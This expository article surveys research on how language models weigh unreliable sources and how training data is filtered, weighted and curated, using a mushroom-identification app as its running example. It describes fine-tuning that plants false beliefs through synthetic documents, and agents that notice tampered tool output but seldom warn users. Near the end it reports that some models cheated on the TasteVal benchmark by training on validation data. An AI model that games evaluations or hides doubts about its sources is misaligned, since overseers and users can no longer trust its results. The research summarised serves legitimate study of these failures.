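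Some of the success with contradictions may come from differences in writing style. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated that task with real news articles, pairing Reuters reports with articles on the same events from unreliable sites and inserting a conflicting detail into each pair. With both articles reading like news, the failure rate rose from 20 to 29 percent for GPT-4o and from 9 to 24 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's failures were refusals to choose, even though it could identify the Reuters article as more trustworthy when asked.

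The single-document task is the one that should worry the app's builders. Several good pages describe the death cap, but the only page that answers a user's question about a rare species may be anonymous.

### A news site against the model's own answer

A model often has its own answer before it reads anything. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984, then told them that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked again. The figure was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites were real, with known popularity and a combined expert rating of reliability. The experiment had almost 670,000 trials.

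If a model first answers 40, then sees a site that gives 60 and changes its answer to 50, its answer has moved by 10. A model that takes reliability into account should move its answer further for more reliable sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if more reliable sites always produce larger moves and 0 if there is no relation. It was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity, so the models hardly responded to either. These correlations mix questions whose answers differ greatly in size, which could hide an effect, so a second measure compared only trials with the same question and the same distortion. The more reliable site produced the larger move 51 or 52 percent of the time, where chance would give 50.

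To separate the two failures, the researchers had the models rate each site before answering again.

| Quantities compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The models' ratings and the expert ratings | 0.41 |
| The size of the move and the models' own ratings | 0.46 |
| The size of the move and the expert ratings | 0.089 |

The models misjudged many sites and also made limited use of their own judgements. Fixing either failure alone would not be enough. A model that followed its present ratings perfectly would still match the experts only as well as those ratings do, at about 0.41. The 0.46 may also overstate the models' performance, because a model that sees an implausible figure before rating the site can mark the site down for it. The rating then reflects the claim and not the source.

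Larger and newer models were better at keeping a correct answer when shown a wrong claim. GPT-5 kept its answer 92 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 58 percent. Their sensitivity to a site's reliability was nearly the same, at 0.032 and 0.026. GPT-5's resistance therefore seems to come from what it knows about the question, which does not help on questions it knows little about. Across question sets, models also made the best use of outside information where their first answers were already the most accurate, and the same was true across models.

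The prompt in this experiment leaves the model to work out how good a source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, removed that difficulty by stating it. They gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint that somebody "thinks the answer is" one of them. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule says that the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by:

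r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r)

A source that is right 75 percent of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9. One that is right 25 percent of the time is guessing and should leave the odds unchanged, and one that is right 10 percent of the time should cut them to a third. A source that is never right rules its answer out.

The models' answers followed the form of Bayes' rule. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about the same factor whether the model had thought that answer likely or unlikely, and it left the relative chances of the other options almost unchanged. But the size of the factor was wrong. For Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the odds rose substantially even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25 percent or zero. A friend's hint had less effect than a professor's but about as much as a dog's. The models could use negative evidence in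 another form, since a hint that the answer was *not* a certain option lowered its odds. These models have only 2 to 3 billion weights, so larger ones might do better.

### Why another study found clear preferences

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Whose Facts Win?*. They showed 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables about an invented person or thing. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. They measured how much the source names changed the probability that the model gave to each answer. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts.

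This study and the one by Ashkinaze and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole disagreement. Differences in design matter more. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two equally plausible claims about something it had no prior knowledge of, so the source was the only reason to prefer either. Ashkinaze and colleagues set one claim against the model's own answer, which the model could then change a little, a lot or not at all. The SMeL Test has tasks of both kinds, and its results split the same way. Models mostly chose the better source when two conflicted, but accepted a bad source when it was the only one.

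The sources differ too. A model can tell a government agency from an account with a random username by name alone, because they are different types of source. The 132 news sites were all of one type, so a model had to know each site's record. Schuster and colleagues also compared sources of the same type, and found that all 13 models leaned towards newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. That fits the finding that popularity influences models more than reliability does.

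A preference in this experiment can also be slight. For Gemma 3 4B, attributing one answer to a government agency and the other to a social media user shifted the probability by only 3.4 points towards the agency, while printing the user's table twice shifted it by about 33 points the other way. Every model came to favour the social media user's answer when that user's table appeared twice. The repeated text caused this shift, rather than the number of people behind the claim, since the models still favoured the agency's answer when two users shared a table that appeared only once.

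The app's builders can therefore do more by removing repeated passages from the fetched pages than by telling the model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues tried giving that instruction, with limited success. In this comparison, fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repetition, together with a prompt about credibility, removed about 78 percent of the effect.

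### Agents and their tools

An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and decide what to do with the results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web for answers to factual questions and replaced the right answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. For example, the results for a question about Germany's chancellor named Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office. The models gave the planted answer 68 percent of the time, and 56 percent of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

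Larger commercial models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still gave the planted answer about half the time when Yang and colleagues tested them on some of the questions. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they gave it 33 to 40 percent of the time. None of these reading tests covers GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may fail less often. But models did not become more sensitive to a source's reliability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, which is a reason not to assume that newer ones have improved.

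The researchers then attached a reliability label to the search results and told six of the models to take it into account. On average, these models gave the planted answer 75.4 percent of the time with no label, 74.9 percent with the label "High" and 70.3 percent with "Low". For Qwen3-30B, the "Low" label cut the rate from 81.9 to 78.0 percent. Naming the source made even less difference, with a rate of 72.2 percent for Reuters and 71.1 percent for X. As in the single-document task, the agent had no rival claim to prefer, because the altered results pointed to one wrong answer, often several times over.

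The agents often noticed that something was wrong. When researchers altered the output of an arithmetic program, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of the reasoning traces in which they adopted the wrong number. Roughly two-thirds or more of those traces contained the correct number. Yet across the search and arithmetic tests, the agents warned the user in only 4.2 percent of the final answers that adopted an altered result.

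How a result reaches a model can matter more than any label. Six models adopted 40.2 percent of the altered numbers when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8 percent when the same numbers came in the user's message. The two set-ups differ in other ways, such as whether the agent can use the tool at all, but the gap is very large. An app that passes a forum post to its model as the output of an "identification tool" may lead the model to trust the post more than it should.

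### Naming the source in the training text

Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining is partly to blame. The web pages a language model learns from usually aren't labelled with their source, so it has to distinguish sources mainly by their style. Developers could write the source at the top of each page, as they can with its date.

To judge new statements by their source, a model must learn from the source's past accuracy. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) built an artificial test of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers that used them. Each definition began with one of two random strings as a source tag. Definitions with one tag always matched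 the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

The model then trained on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but without any questions that could show which definitions were right. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned more from the reliable source because of the sources' records. The effect was small, and within one family of models it became noticeable only at about 1 billion weights. When the researchers asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did best on aliases whose definitions had a third tag it had never seen before, which is hard to explain. That did not happen when the model trained on all the definitions together.

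Allen-Zhu and Li ran another artificial test in 2024, which Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They mixed invented biographies with unrelated text and found that a model memorised the biographies better when a special token came before each one. They argued that the token helped the model recognise a valuable source, and compared it to adding web addresses to pages.

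Gao and colleagues tested real web addresses in ordinary pretraining. Their method, MeCo, puts a page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. The model reads the address but is not trained to predict it. The addresses are removed for the last tenth of training so that the model also learns to work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 over ten tests. Standard training on the same amount of text gave 55.7 and took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo needed a third less text. The one-point gain comes from single runs, but gains appeared at four model sizes and with three collections of web text.

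Gao and colleagues then changed the tags to find out what they do:

| Tag in front of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain | 56.7 |
| Random string standing for the domain | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real addresses, so the model did not need to already know anything about Wikipedia. It could still have learned about reliability, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used random strings as tags. But topic labels, which do not identify a source, worked almost as well. The tags seem to help mainly by grouping similar pages, so the benchmark gain is little evidence that the model learned which sources to trust.

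Gao and colleagues' model learned what kind of text goes with a web address. It answered 60.9 percent of common-sense questions correctly when a trivia site's address came before them, compared with 53.6 percent with 4chan's address and 54.7 percent with none. However, users of the mushroom app will not type an address before their questions.

Suppose 300 folklore pages say that garlic keeps its colour beside a safe mushroom, and 100 medical pages say that the test is worthless. Without tags, a model that reproduces these proportions gives the folk answer 75 percent of the time. If each page is tagged with its address, the model can learn to give the folk answer after a folklore address and the medical answer after a medical one. The tags don't determine which answer it gives when a user asks without an address, so it has to learn a default some other way. A final phase of training on untagged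 pages would push it back towards giving the folk answer 75 percent of the time.

### Text marked as false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model still learns a claim from pages marked as false, the most explicit label that builders could add. A language model wrote articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They say that a model believes the claim if it uses it in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and keeps to it when challenged. The method often produced belief in this sense, though less reliably for claims that contradict basic knowledge.

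In a further test, each document began with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which statements were false. Both notices weakened belief only in egregiously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They made little or no difference to belief in more plausible claims, including invented technical details and recent events. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised from the notice that the documents were false.

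The apparent prestige of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference. The model learned the claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous experts, invented ones or nobody. Rewriting technical language in everyday terms weakened the model's belief in the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

A likely reason is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting the words on a page, and a notice at the top labelling the page false does not reverse the direction of the training. Suppose a page claims that garlic that keeps its colour means the mushroom is "safe", and the model gives that last word a probability of 5 percent. The gap between that and certainty is 0.95, so training pushes the model strongly towards "safe". If a notice leads the model to expect a false statement, it might give the word 60 percent. The gap would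 shrink to 0.4, and the push would be weaker but still towards "safe". Learning to produce the claim only after the notice would protect the model, but nothing guarantees that it will learn this.

Slocum and colleagues did block the learning with one change, which was to open the training conversations with an instruction saying that certain facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When asked without the instruction, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents instead prevented belief in the egregious claims but not in all the others.

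These results don't mean that a page debunking the garlic test will teach the app to recommend it. A debunking page states in its own text that the test fails, whereas these documents asserted the falsehood throughout, beneath a notice. Belief also usually appeared only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one claim. But keeping a large collection of folklore in the training data and merely labelling it "unreliable" would be much like repeating the experiment.

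### Training a model against what it has learned

A model can also learn to state something while its other outputs still favour the opposite. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The model then wrote wrong answers to new questions in the same subject, but when choosing between listed answers, it still gave the true one a higher probability.

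The training also affected answers to unrelated questions, some of which graders classed as *misaligned*, meaning roughly harmful or contrary to what people want from an assistant. The misaligned share was 4 percent after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60 percent after training on the most absurd mathematics, although none of the training answers were harmful. The lower the probability the model had assigned to the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became.

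To get closer to real updates, the researchers took 12 recent events for which the model strongly favoured the true outcome, and trained it to state a false one. A language model wrote the training text in two ways. In one, it was told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, it was given a description of a world in which the outcome had happened, with its consequences. Training on the second kind of text produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Misalignment was highest where a measure of the trained model's internal activity still favoured the true outcome. Ordinary content filters flagged almost none of either kind of text.

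This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that an instruction to pretend protected the model. The results may differ because Slocum and colleagues left the instruction in the training conversations, so the model could learn to give the false answer only when it was present. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the instruction to write the answers and then deleted it, so the model learned to give the false answer with nothing in the conversation to explain it.

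The finding could also matter for true updates. If toxicologists reclassify a species as poisonous, the app's model may still favour "edible", and thousands of bare statements that the species is poisonous would contradict what it had learned, just as a falsehood would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this risk but did not test it, because the model already favoured every true outcome in their experiment. Until someone tests it, it seems prudent to train on pages that also explain the change, such as a report of the poisonings and the toxin that chemists found.

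### What learning "the folklore site says so" would require

Reading a page should often teach a model that a source makes a claim, without teaching it that the claim is true. A model that had learned that the folklore site makes the garlic claim would repeat the claim when asked what the site recommends, but answer no when asked whether the test works. Learning to predict text can be enough to teach a model to complete the site's own pages, provided the text identifies the site. Builders can use tags to identify it, which is one of several things they can do with a source they have assessed.

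The question without a source is harder to answer, because the answer has to depend on the site's record. Training on most web pages rewards a model for predicting what the page says, and offers few cases where a later answer shows whether the page was right. The first stage of the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues consisted largely of such cases. The app's builders could imitate it by training on tagged captions and the mycologist's verdicts on the same photographs, so that captions from careful uploaders predict the verdicts and captions from careless ones do not.

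New evidence about a source should also change how credible its earlier claims are. Suppose an app has learned 50 claims about whether species are edible from a site that seemed to be right 90 percent of the time, and checks then show that the true figure is 60 percent. If nothing else is known about the 50 species, the credibility of each claim should fall from 90 to 60 percent. A database that records where each claim came from can update all 50 immediately. To test whether a language model can do the same, researchers could train it on claims tagged with their source, then on evidence that the source is often wrong, and ask about the old claims without mentioning the source. If the model's answers did not change, it would have learned the claims without keeping a usable link to where they came from.

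## Choosing what to do with assessed data

Suppose an unfamiliar website lists 50 mushroom species as edible, and the app's builders estimate that the site is right 60 percent of the time. They can discard the list, give it less weight, correct it, store it with the site named as the source, wait for more evidence, or pay an expert to check it.

| Response | What the app needs to know | Cost if the assessment is wrong |
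|---|---|---|
| Discard | That the item does more harm than good | The app loses good information, perhaps the only page on a species |
| Give less weight | Roughly how large the source's errors are | Some of the error gets in, or some good data goes to waste |
| Correct | The right answer, or the size and direction of the error | A right item becomes wrong, or an error doubles |
| Tag with the source | Where the item came from | A language model may repeat the claim whatever the tag says |
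| Wait | That better evidence is likely to arrive | Users go without the information in the meantime |
| Ask a better source | Who knows more, and what they charge | The app pays for nothing, or trusts an expert's mistake |

If the builders keep a copy of everything they discard or correct, they can restore it later, but they can't easily remove what a model has learned from a page. When an assessment is shaky, waiting or storing the claim in a database under the site's name is therefore safer than training on it. The response can also depend on what the page claims. As with undated pages, the app can pass on the site's warnings immediately and hold back its 50 claims that a species is safe.

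### A large biased source and a small trusted one

Anyone who gives a source less weight must decide how much less. Suppose users of the app report sightings of a rare species, and we want to estimate what share are genuine. The mycologist has checked 100 reports chosen at random and found that about half are genuine. The standard error of that estimate, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 0.05. Forum members have judged 10,000 more reports, so the standard error of their estimate is only 0.005. But they tend to accept lookalikes, which makes their estimate 0.03 too high on average.

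If the app gives the forum's figure a weight of w and the mycologist's figure the remaining 1 − w, then:

(typical error)² = (1 − w)² × 0.05² + w² × (0.005² + 0.03²)

| Method | Weight on the forum | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reports only | 0% | 0.050 |
| All reports pooled equally | 99% | 0.030 |
| Best weighting | 73% | 0.026 |

The forum deserves most of the weight despite its bias, because that bias is smaller than the chance error in 100 trusted reports.

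But the builders need to know the bias to find the best weight, and 100 trusted reports are too few to measure it well. They can estimate it only from the gap between the two figures. With no bias, chance would typically make that gap 0.050, and with a bias of 0.03 it would typically be 0.059, so the builders can't tell the two cases apart. If the bias is actually 0.10 and they still put 73 percent of the weight on the forum, the typical error is 0.074, which is worse than ignoring the forum.

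Subtracting the measured gap from the forum's figure doesn't help, because it gives back the mycologist's figure, with its error of 0.05. To detect a bias of 0.03 at twice the standard error, the builders would need about 1,250 trusted reports, which would cost €6,250. Those reports alone would give an error of 0.014, and adding the forum with the best weight would only lower it to 0.013, so they would hardly need the forum. If the forum accepts lookalikes at about the same rate for many species, the builders can instead estimate the bias by combining checks on all of them.

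### Weighting many untrusted sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, make the same trade-off for classifiers that learn from many sources. They compare each source with a small reference set using a measure called the *discrepancy*, which is the largest gap between average loss on the source's data and average loss on the reference set for any classifier the learner could produce. If some classifier agrees well with the forum's captions but badly with the mycologist's, the two sets of captions teach different things. To look for such a classifier, the researchers reverse all the labels in one of the two datasets and train on both together.

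They then choose weights α that add up to 1 and make this sum as small as possible:

Σ αᵢ × dᵢ + λ × √(Σ αᵢ² / mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the discrepancy of source i and mᵢ is its number of examples. The left part is small when most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the reference set. The part under the root is small when each source's weight is proportional to its size, which averages out chance errors. The researchers choose λ, which balances the two parts, by testing different values on held-out parts of the reference set. A very large λ is effectively the same as pooling all the data. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the reference set, or to the reference set itself if it counts as a source.

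With 100 trusted reports at a discrepancy of 0 and 10,000 forum reports at a discrepancy of 0.03, setting λ to 1 puts 96 percent of the weight on the forum reports. Setting λ to 0.3 or less puts all the weight on the trusted reports.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method by classifying reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. For each product, the classifier had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. The weighted method misclassified 28.9 percent of test reviews, compared with 30.1 percent for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 percent for pooling all the reviews. Two median rules of the kind used in federated learning misclassified 32.9 percent.

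The gain is small, but the method also works when most sources are bad. In a second set of experiments, 59 sources supplied photographs of animals, and the researchers corrupted some of the sources, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 10 corrupted sources, the method did significantly better than the geometric median in 32 of 510 comparisons and about equally well in the rest. With 50 corrupted sources, it did better in 504, because the median needs most sources to be uncorrupted.

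It could also work for the 200 phones, because each phone can calculate its own discrepancy if the server sends it the reference set. A dishonest phone could report a false figure, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the calculation on secure hardware. The reference set of 100 reviews was probably large enough because the method mostly had to spot gross differences. A bias of 0.03 would be much harder to find. The method also gives each source a single weight, which, like a single trust score, can't reflect that a forum member knows Bavaria but not Yunnan. A few planted captions would barely change a source's average loss.

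### How strict a filter should be

In pretraining, developers mostly discard. How much they should discard depends on how much training the model will get.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the benefit of filtering depends on how long a model trains. They studied models that match images to captions. From 128 million image-caption pairs, a common filter kept the tenth whose captions fitted best. When the models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percent. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pairs gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered tenth had seen each pair more than 30 times.

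A model learns less from a good example each time it rereads it. Suppose a good page about mushrooms is worth 8 points on its first reading and its value halves with each rereading, while a weaker page is worth 3 points on its first reading. The second reading of a good page is worth 4 points, more than a new weak page, but the third is worth only 2. With 1,000 good pages, the builders should use only those for the first 2,000 readings and then start adding the weaker pages.

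Later work on language models found the same shift without repeating any data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent. The top 3 percent gave the best test scores when training used around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the top 10 percent at around 10²², and the top 30 percent beyond 10²³. By their fitted formula, ten times as much computation multiplies the best share to keep by about 1.8. The shift was much slower when they trained a model of fixed size for longer, so model size seems to matter more than length of training.

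*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that the unfiltered crawl eventually gives better results than filtered data as models grow, offers an explanation for why size matters. The paper proves its explanation for a very simple linear model trained on several unrelated kinds of text. If the model has enough capacity for all of them, the useless kinds don't interfere with learning the useful ones. If it doesn't, it fails to learn roughly whatever contributes least to the average loss, which can be something rare and important. Filtering therefore helps a small model by freeing capacity for useful text.

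In one set of experiments, researchers took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and applied five filters, the strictest of which left 2.1 percent. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually predicted good text better when they trained on the unfiltered sample, but a model with 15 million weights never seemed likely to. Even a filter that only removed pages not in English eventually gave worse results than no filter, although the tests were in English. The researchers also added documents whose words they had shuffled, so that "Paris" and "France" still appeared together but in no sensible order. A model with 330 million weights eventually did better with these documents than without them, except in the most extreme mixture, which had eight times as much shuffled text as intact text.

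For the whole crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that the unfiltered version would outperform the filtered one at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the estimate they give for today's largest pretraining runs (5 × 10²⁶). For now, the finding supports loosening filters rather than removing them.

*Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026), a German experiment, seems to point the other way. Its models had 350 million weights and were each trained on 100 billion tokens in total. Models trained 3.6 times over on a strictly filtered 28 billion tokens averaged 39.24 on six tests, compared with 34.35 for models trained once on 100 billion random tokens. But this training took only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a range where strict filters also did better in the 2025 study. Strictness alone was not enough, since training 4.8 times over on another team's filtered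 set of 21 billion tokens gave a score of 33.14, lower than with random text. The training data for a model small enough to run on a phone, like the mushroom app's, should therefore be strictly filtered, if the builders have a good filter.

The amount of training also affects how often to repeat scarce specialist text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested mixing a small music collection into general pretraining text. In runs of up to 30 billion tokens, the best share of music was 10 percent, the highest tested. At 200 billion tokens it was 2 to 5 percent, because a larger share repeated the collection so often that the model began to memorise it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that scarce text can usefully be repeated much more in such a mixture than on its own. So the app's builders can repeat their mushroom pages many times, but should lower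 the pages' share as training gets longer.

These results are about noise, not false claims in good prose. *Bitter Lesson* predicts that a model will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it often reads that claim, but argues that such text is rare. For exam questions in four subjects, a language model found at least 12 times as many crawled pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. That is reassuring for astronomy, but nobody has done the same count for the garlic test.

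### Keeping weaker text and avoiding repeats

Developers of large models have started to keep more text. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, which builds AI models for programming, changed its method between two models, both trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. For M.1, it kept only text it was confident was good, and the best subsets were repeated too often during training. For XS.2, it rated pages separately for noise and for information, because a page full of menus and adverts can still contain useful facts.

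Poolside's new filter removed only the web pages that were clearly noise, 25.8 percent of the total, and recovered about a third of the good pages that the old rules had thrown out. Poolside sorted the remaining pages into tiers by score and took more of the training text from the better tiers. It changed the model's design and the mixture of sources at the same time, so the finished model doesn't show how much the extra pages helped. Poolside's rating scale puts misinformation in a class described as harmful to training, separate from pages that are merely untidy.

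When good text runs short, developers can also generate more. *Recycling the Web* (2025) mixed selected AI-written documents with the best web pages so that the model would see the same pages less often.

*CuraWeb* treats quality, repetition and variety as one problem. Its developers sort pages into about 49,000 clusters by meaning. A page gets a high diversity score if its cluster is loose and far from the others, and a low one if it sits among many similar pages. The combined score is:

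score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × diversity

Suppose many pages already cover the death cap, and another good one has a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1, while a plainer page on a rare genus has a quality of 0.7 and a diversity of 0.8. With a weight of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on diversity, the pages score 0.58 and 0.74. The page on the rare genus is therefore more likely to enter the training text, although a quality filter would rank it lower.

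The developers also remove pages that mean the same thing in different words, which MinHash misses. Deleting a page for a single match was wrong in 37.5 percent of cases, even at the highest level of similarity. They therefore give each match penalty points and delete a page only when its matches add up to 10 points, which lowered the error rate to 28 percent. That is still high, and the remaining errors could be dangerous for a mushroom app, because many species pages come from one template and differ only in the name and the verdict on edibility that the app needs.

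Models with 3 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens of CuraWeb averaged 48.07 on ten tests, while those trained on DCLM's selection averaged 46.25. Of the five collections compared, FineWeb-Edu had the highest quality score but the lowest test average, 44.26. Almost half of its pages fell into three subject areas. These results support the advice of Nait Saada and colleagues to use filters to remove bad data in bulk rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset.

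### Bad text as practice

Some researchers go further and see a use for harmful text. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Kenneth Li and others argued in 2025 that pretraining a model with toxic text gives it better internal representations, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards. This is plausible, since later training can suppress a behaviour more precisely if the model represents it distinctly. A model trained without any insults may also fail to recognise them.

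The argument depends on somebody doing the later training well. It also applies better to toxic language than to false claims. Insults have recognisable wording, so a model can learn them as a type of text and then avoid it, but a sentence that wrongly calls a species edible looks like any other sentence in a field guide. Other experiments are discouraging too. Instruction training only partly repaired the models that Xing and colleagues had damaged with junk posts, and warnings at the top of false documents did little to stop a model from learning plausible claims as true. The app's builders could get the same benefit at less risk from pages that describe the garlic test and refute it.

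### Paying for better answers

*Active learning* lets a learner choose which examples to have labelled. Hanika and colleagues distinguish three settings, in which the learner invents an example, picks one from a collection, or decides whether to request a label for each example as it arrives. The most popular rule, *uncertainty sampling*, selects the examples for which the classifier's prediction is least certain. If the app gives one photograph a 52 percent probability of "poisonous" and another 97 percent, it requests a label for the first.

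Uncertainty sampling misses errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. If a classifier has learned from the image site that moonlight mushrooms are edible, it will label them edible with fairly high confidence, so the method will select other photographs for checking. Other methods select examples on which several classifiers disagree, or estimate how much each label would improve accuracy. Classifiers trained on the same wrong captions may all make the same mistake, so some of the photographs checked should still be chosen at random.

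Hanika and colleagues list as open problems how to ask several experts of differing quality, and how to know what each can answer and at what price. Suppose a learner can ask forum members and the mycologist whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous. Each forum member charges €0.40 per judgement, judges independently and is right 80 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the time for moonlight mushrooms. The mycologist charges €5 and, for simplicity, is always right.

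| Method | Average cost, ordinary photograph | Right on ordinary photographs | Right on moonlight mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | €0.40 | 80% | 30% |
| Majority of five members | €2.00 | 94% | 16% |
| Two members, then the mycologist if they disagree | €2.40 | 96% | 51% |
| Mycologist | €5.00 | 100% | 100% |

Forum members are good value for ordinary photographs. For moonlight mushrooms, paying more members makes the answer worse, because most of them make the same mistake. Asking the mycologist when two members disagree helps, but half the answers are still wrong. The app should send every photograph that could show a species with a deadly lookalike straight to the mycologist, and use the forum for the rest.

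Prices also matter when the question is about a share rather than a single photograph. In the reported sightings example, the best weighting had a typical error of 0.0260. Another 10,000 forum reports would lower it only to 0.0259, because they repeat the same bias. Another 100 trusted reports would cost €500 and lower it to 0.0231.

### AI systems that design the filters

Choosing rules, cutoffs and mixtures takes skilled people a long time, and AI systems now do part of the work. *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of language models. The first reads 100 sample pages and lists their faults, the second writes cleaning instructions, the third applies the instructions to 500 pages, and the fourth rates 50 of the results from 1 to 10 and explains what went wrong. The second then improves the best instructions so far. The loop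 ran 30 times for each of eight kinds of academic web text.

Cleaning with the final instructions reduced the text from 672 billion tokens to 504 billion, mostly by removing clutter and repairing formatting without rewriting the content. Models with 3 billion weights averaged 44.13 on 18 tests after training on the cleaned text, and 40.17 after training on the original. Models trained on text cleaned with instructions that the judge rated lower averaged 41.20, so repeatedly improving the instructions helped. The gains were mostly in tests of knowledge. The score fell by 3.1 points on HellaSwag, the test of everyday reasoning, perhaps because cleaning removed informal language.

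The judge is the loop's weak point. Training a model on every candidate would take thousands of GPU hours each time, so the system relies on ratings of 50 pages instead. Mi and colleagues call these ratings a noisy substitute and warn that short trial runs may be no better, because the ranking of two strategies can reverse as training continues.

Poolside automated the choice of how to mix its data sources. It trained about 60 small models on different mixtures of more than 50 groups of data, fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, and searched for the best one. In a trial with a larger model, the chosen mixture raised scores on a programming test by 43 percent and on MMLU by 5 percent compared with the mixture its staff had designed, but lowered scores on one set of science questions by 6.8 percent. These results fit Poolside's main aim for the search, which was to improve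 programming.

AI systems can also run this kind of research themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research problems, including curating pretraining data. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computation than the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts. The paper doesn't give a separate score for data curation, so the lead may be larger or smaller there.

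Some of the tested models cheated, most often by training on the validation data, which was against the rules of every problem. The auditors found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models. If the app's builders let an AI system design their filters, they should still keep some of the mycologist's photographs where it can't reach them, and use those to judge the filters.
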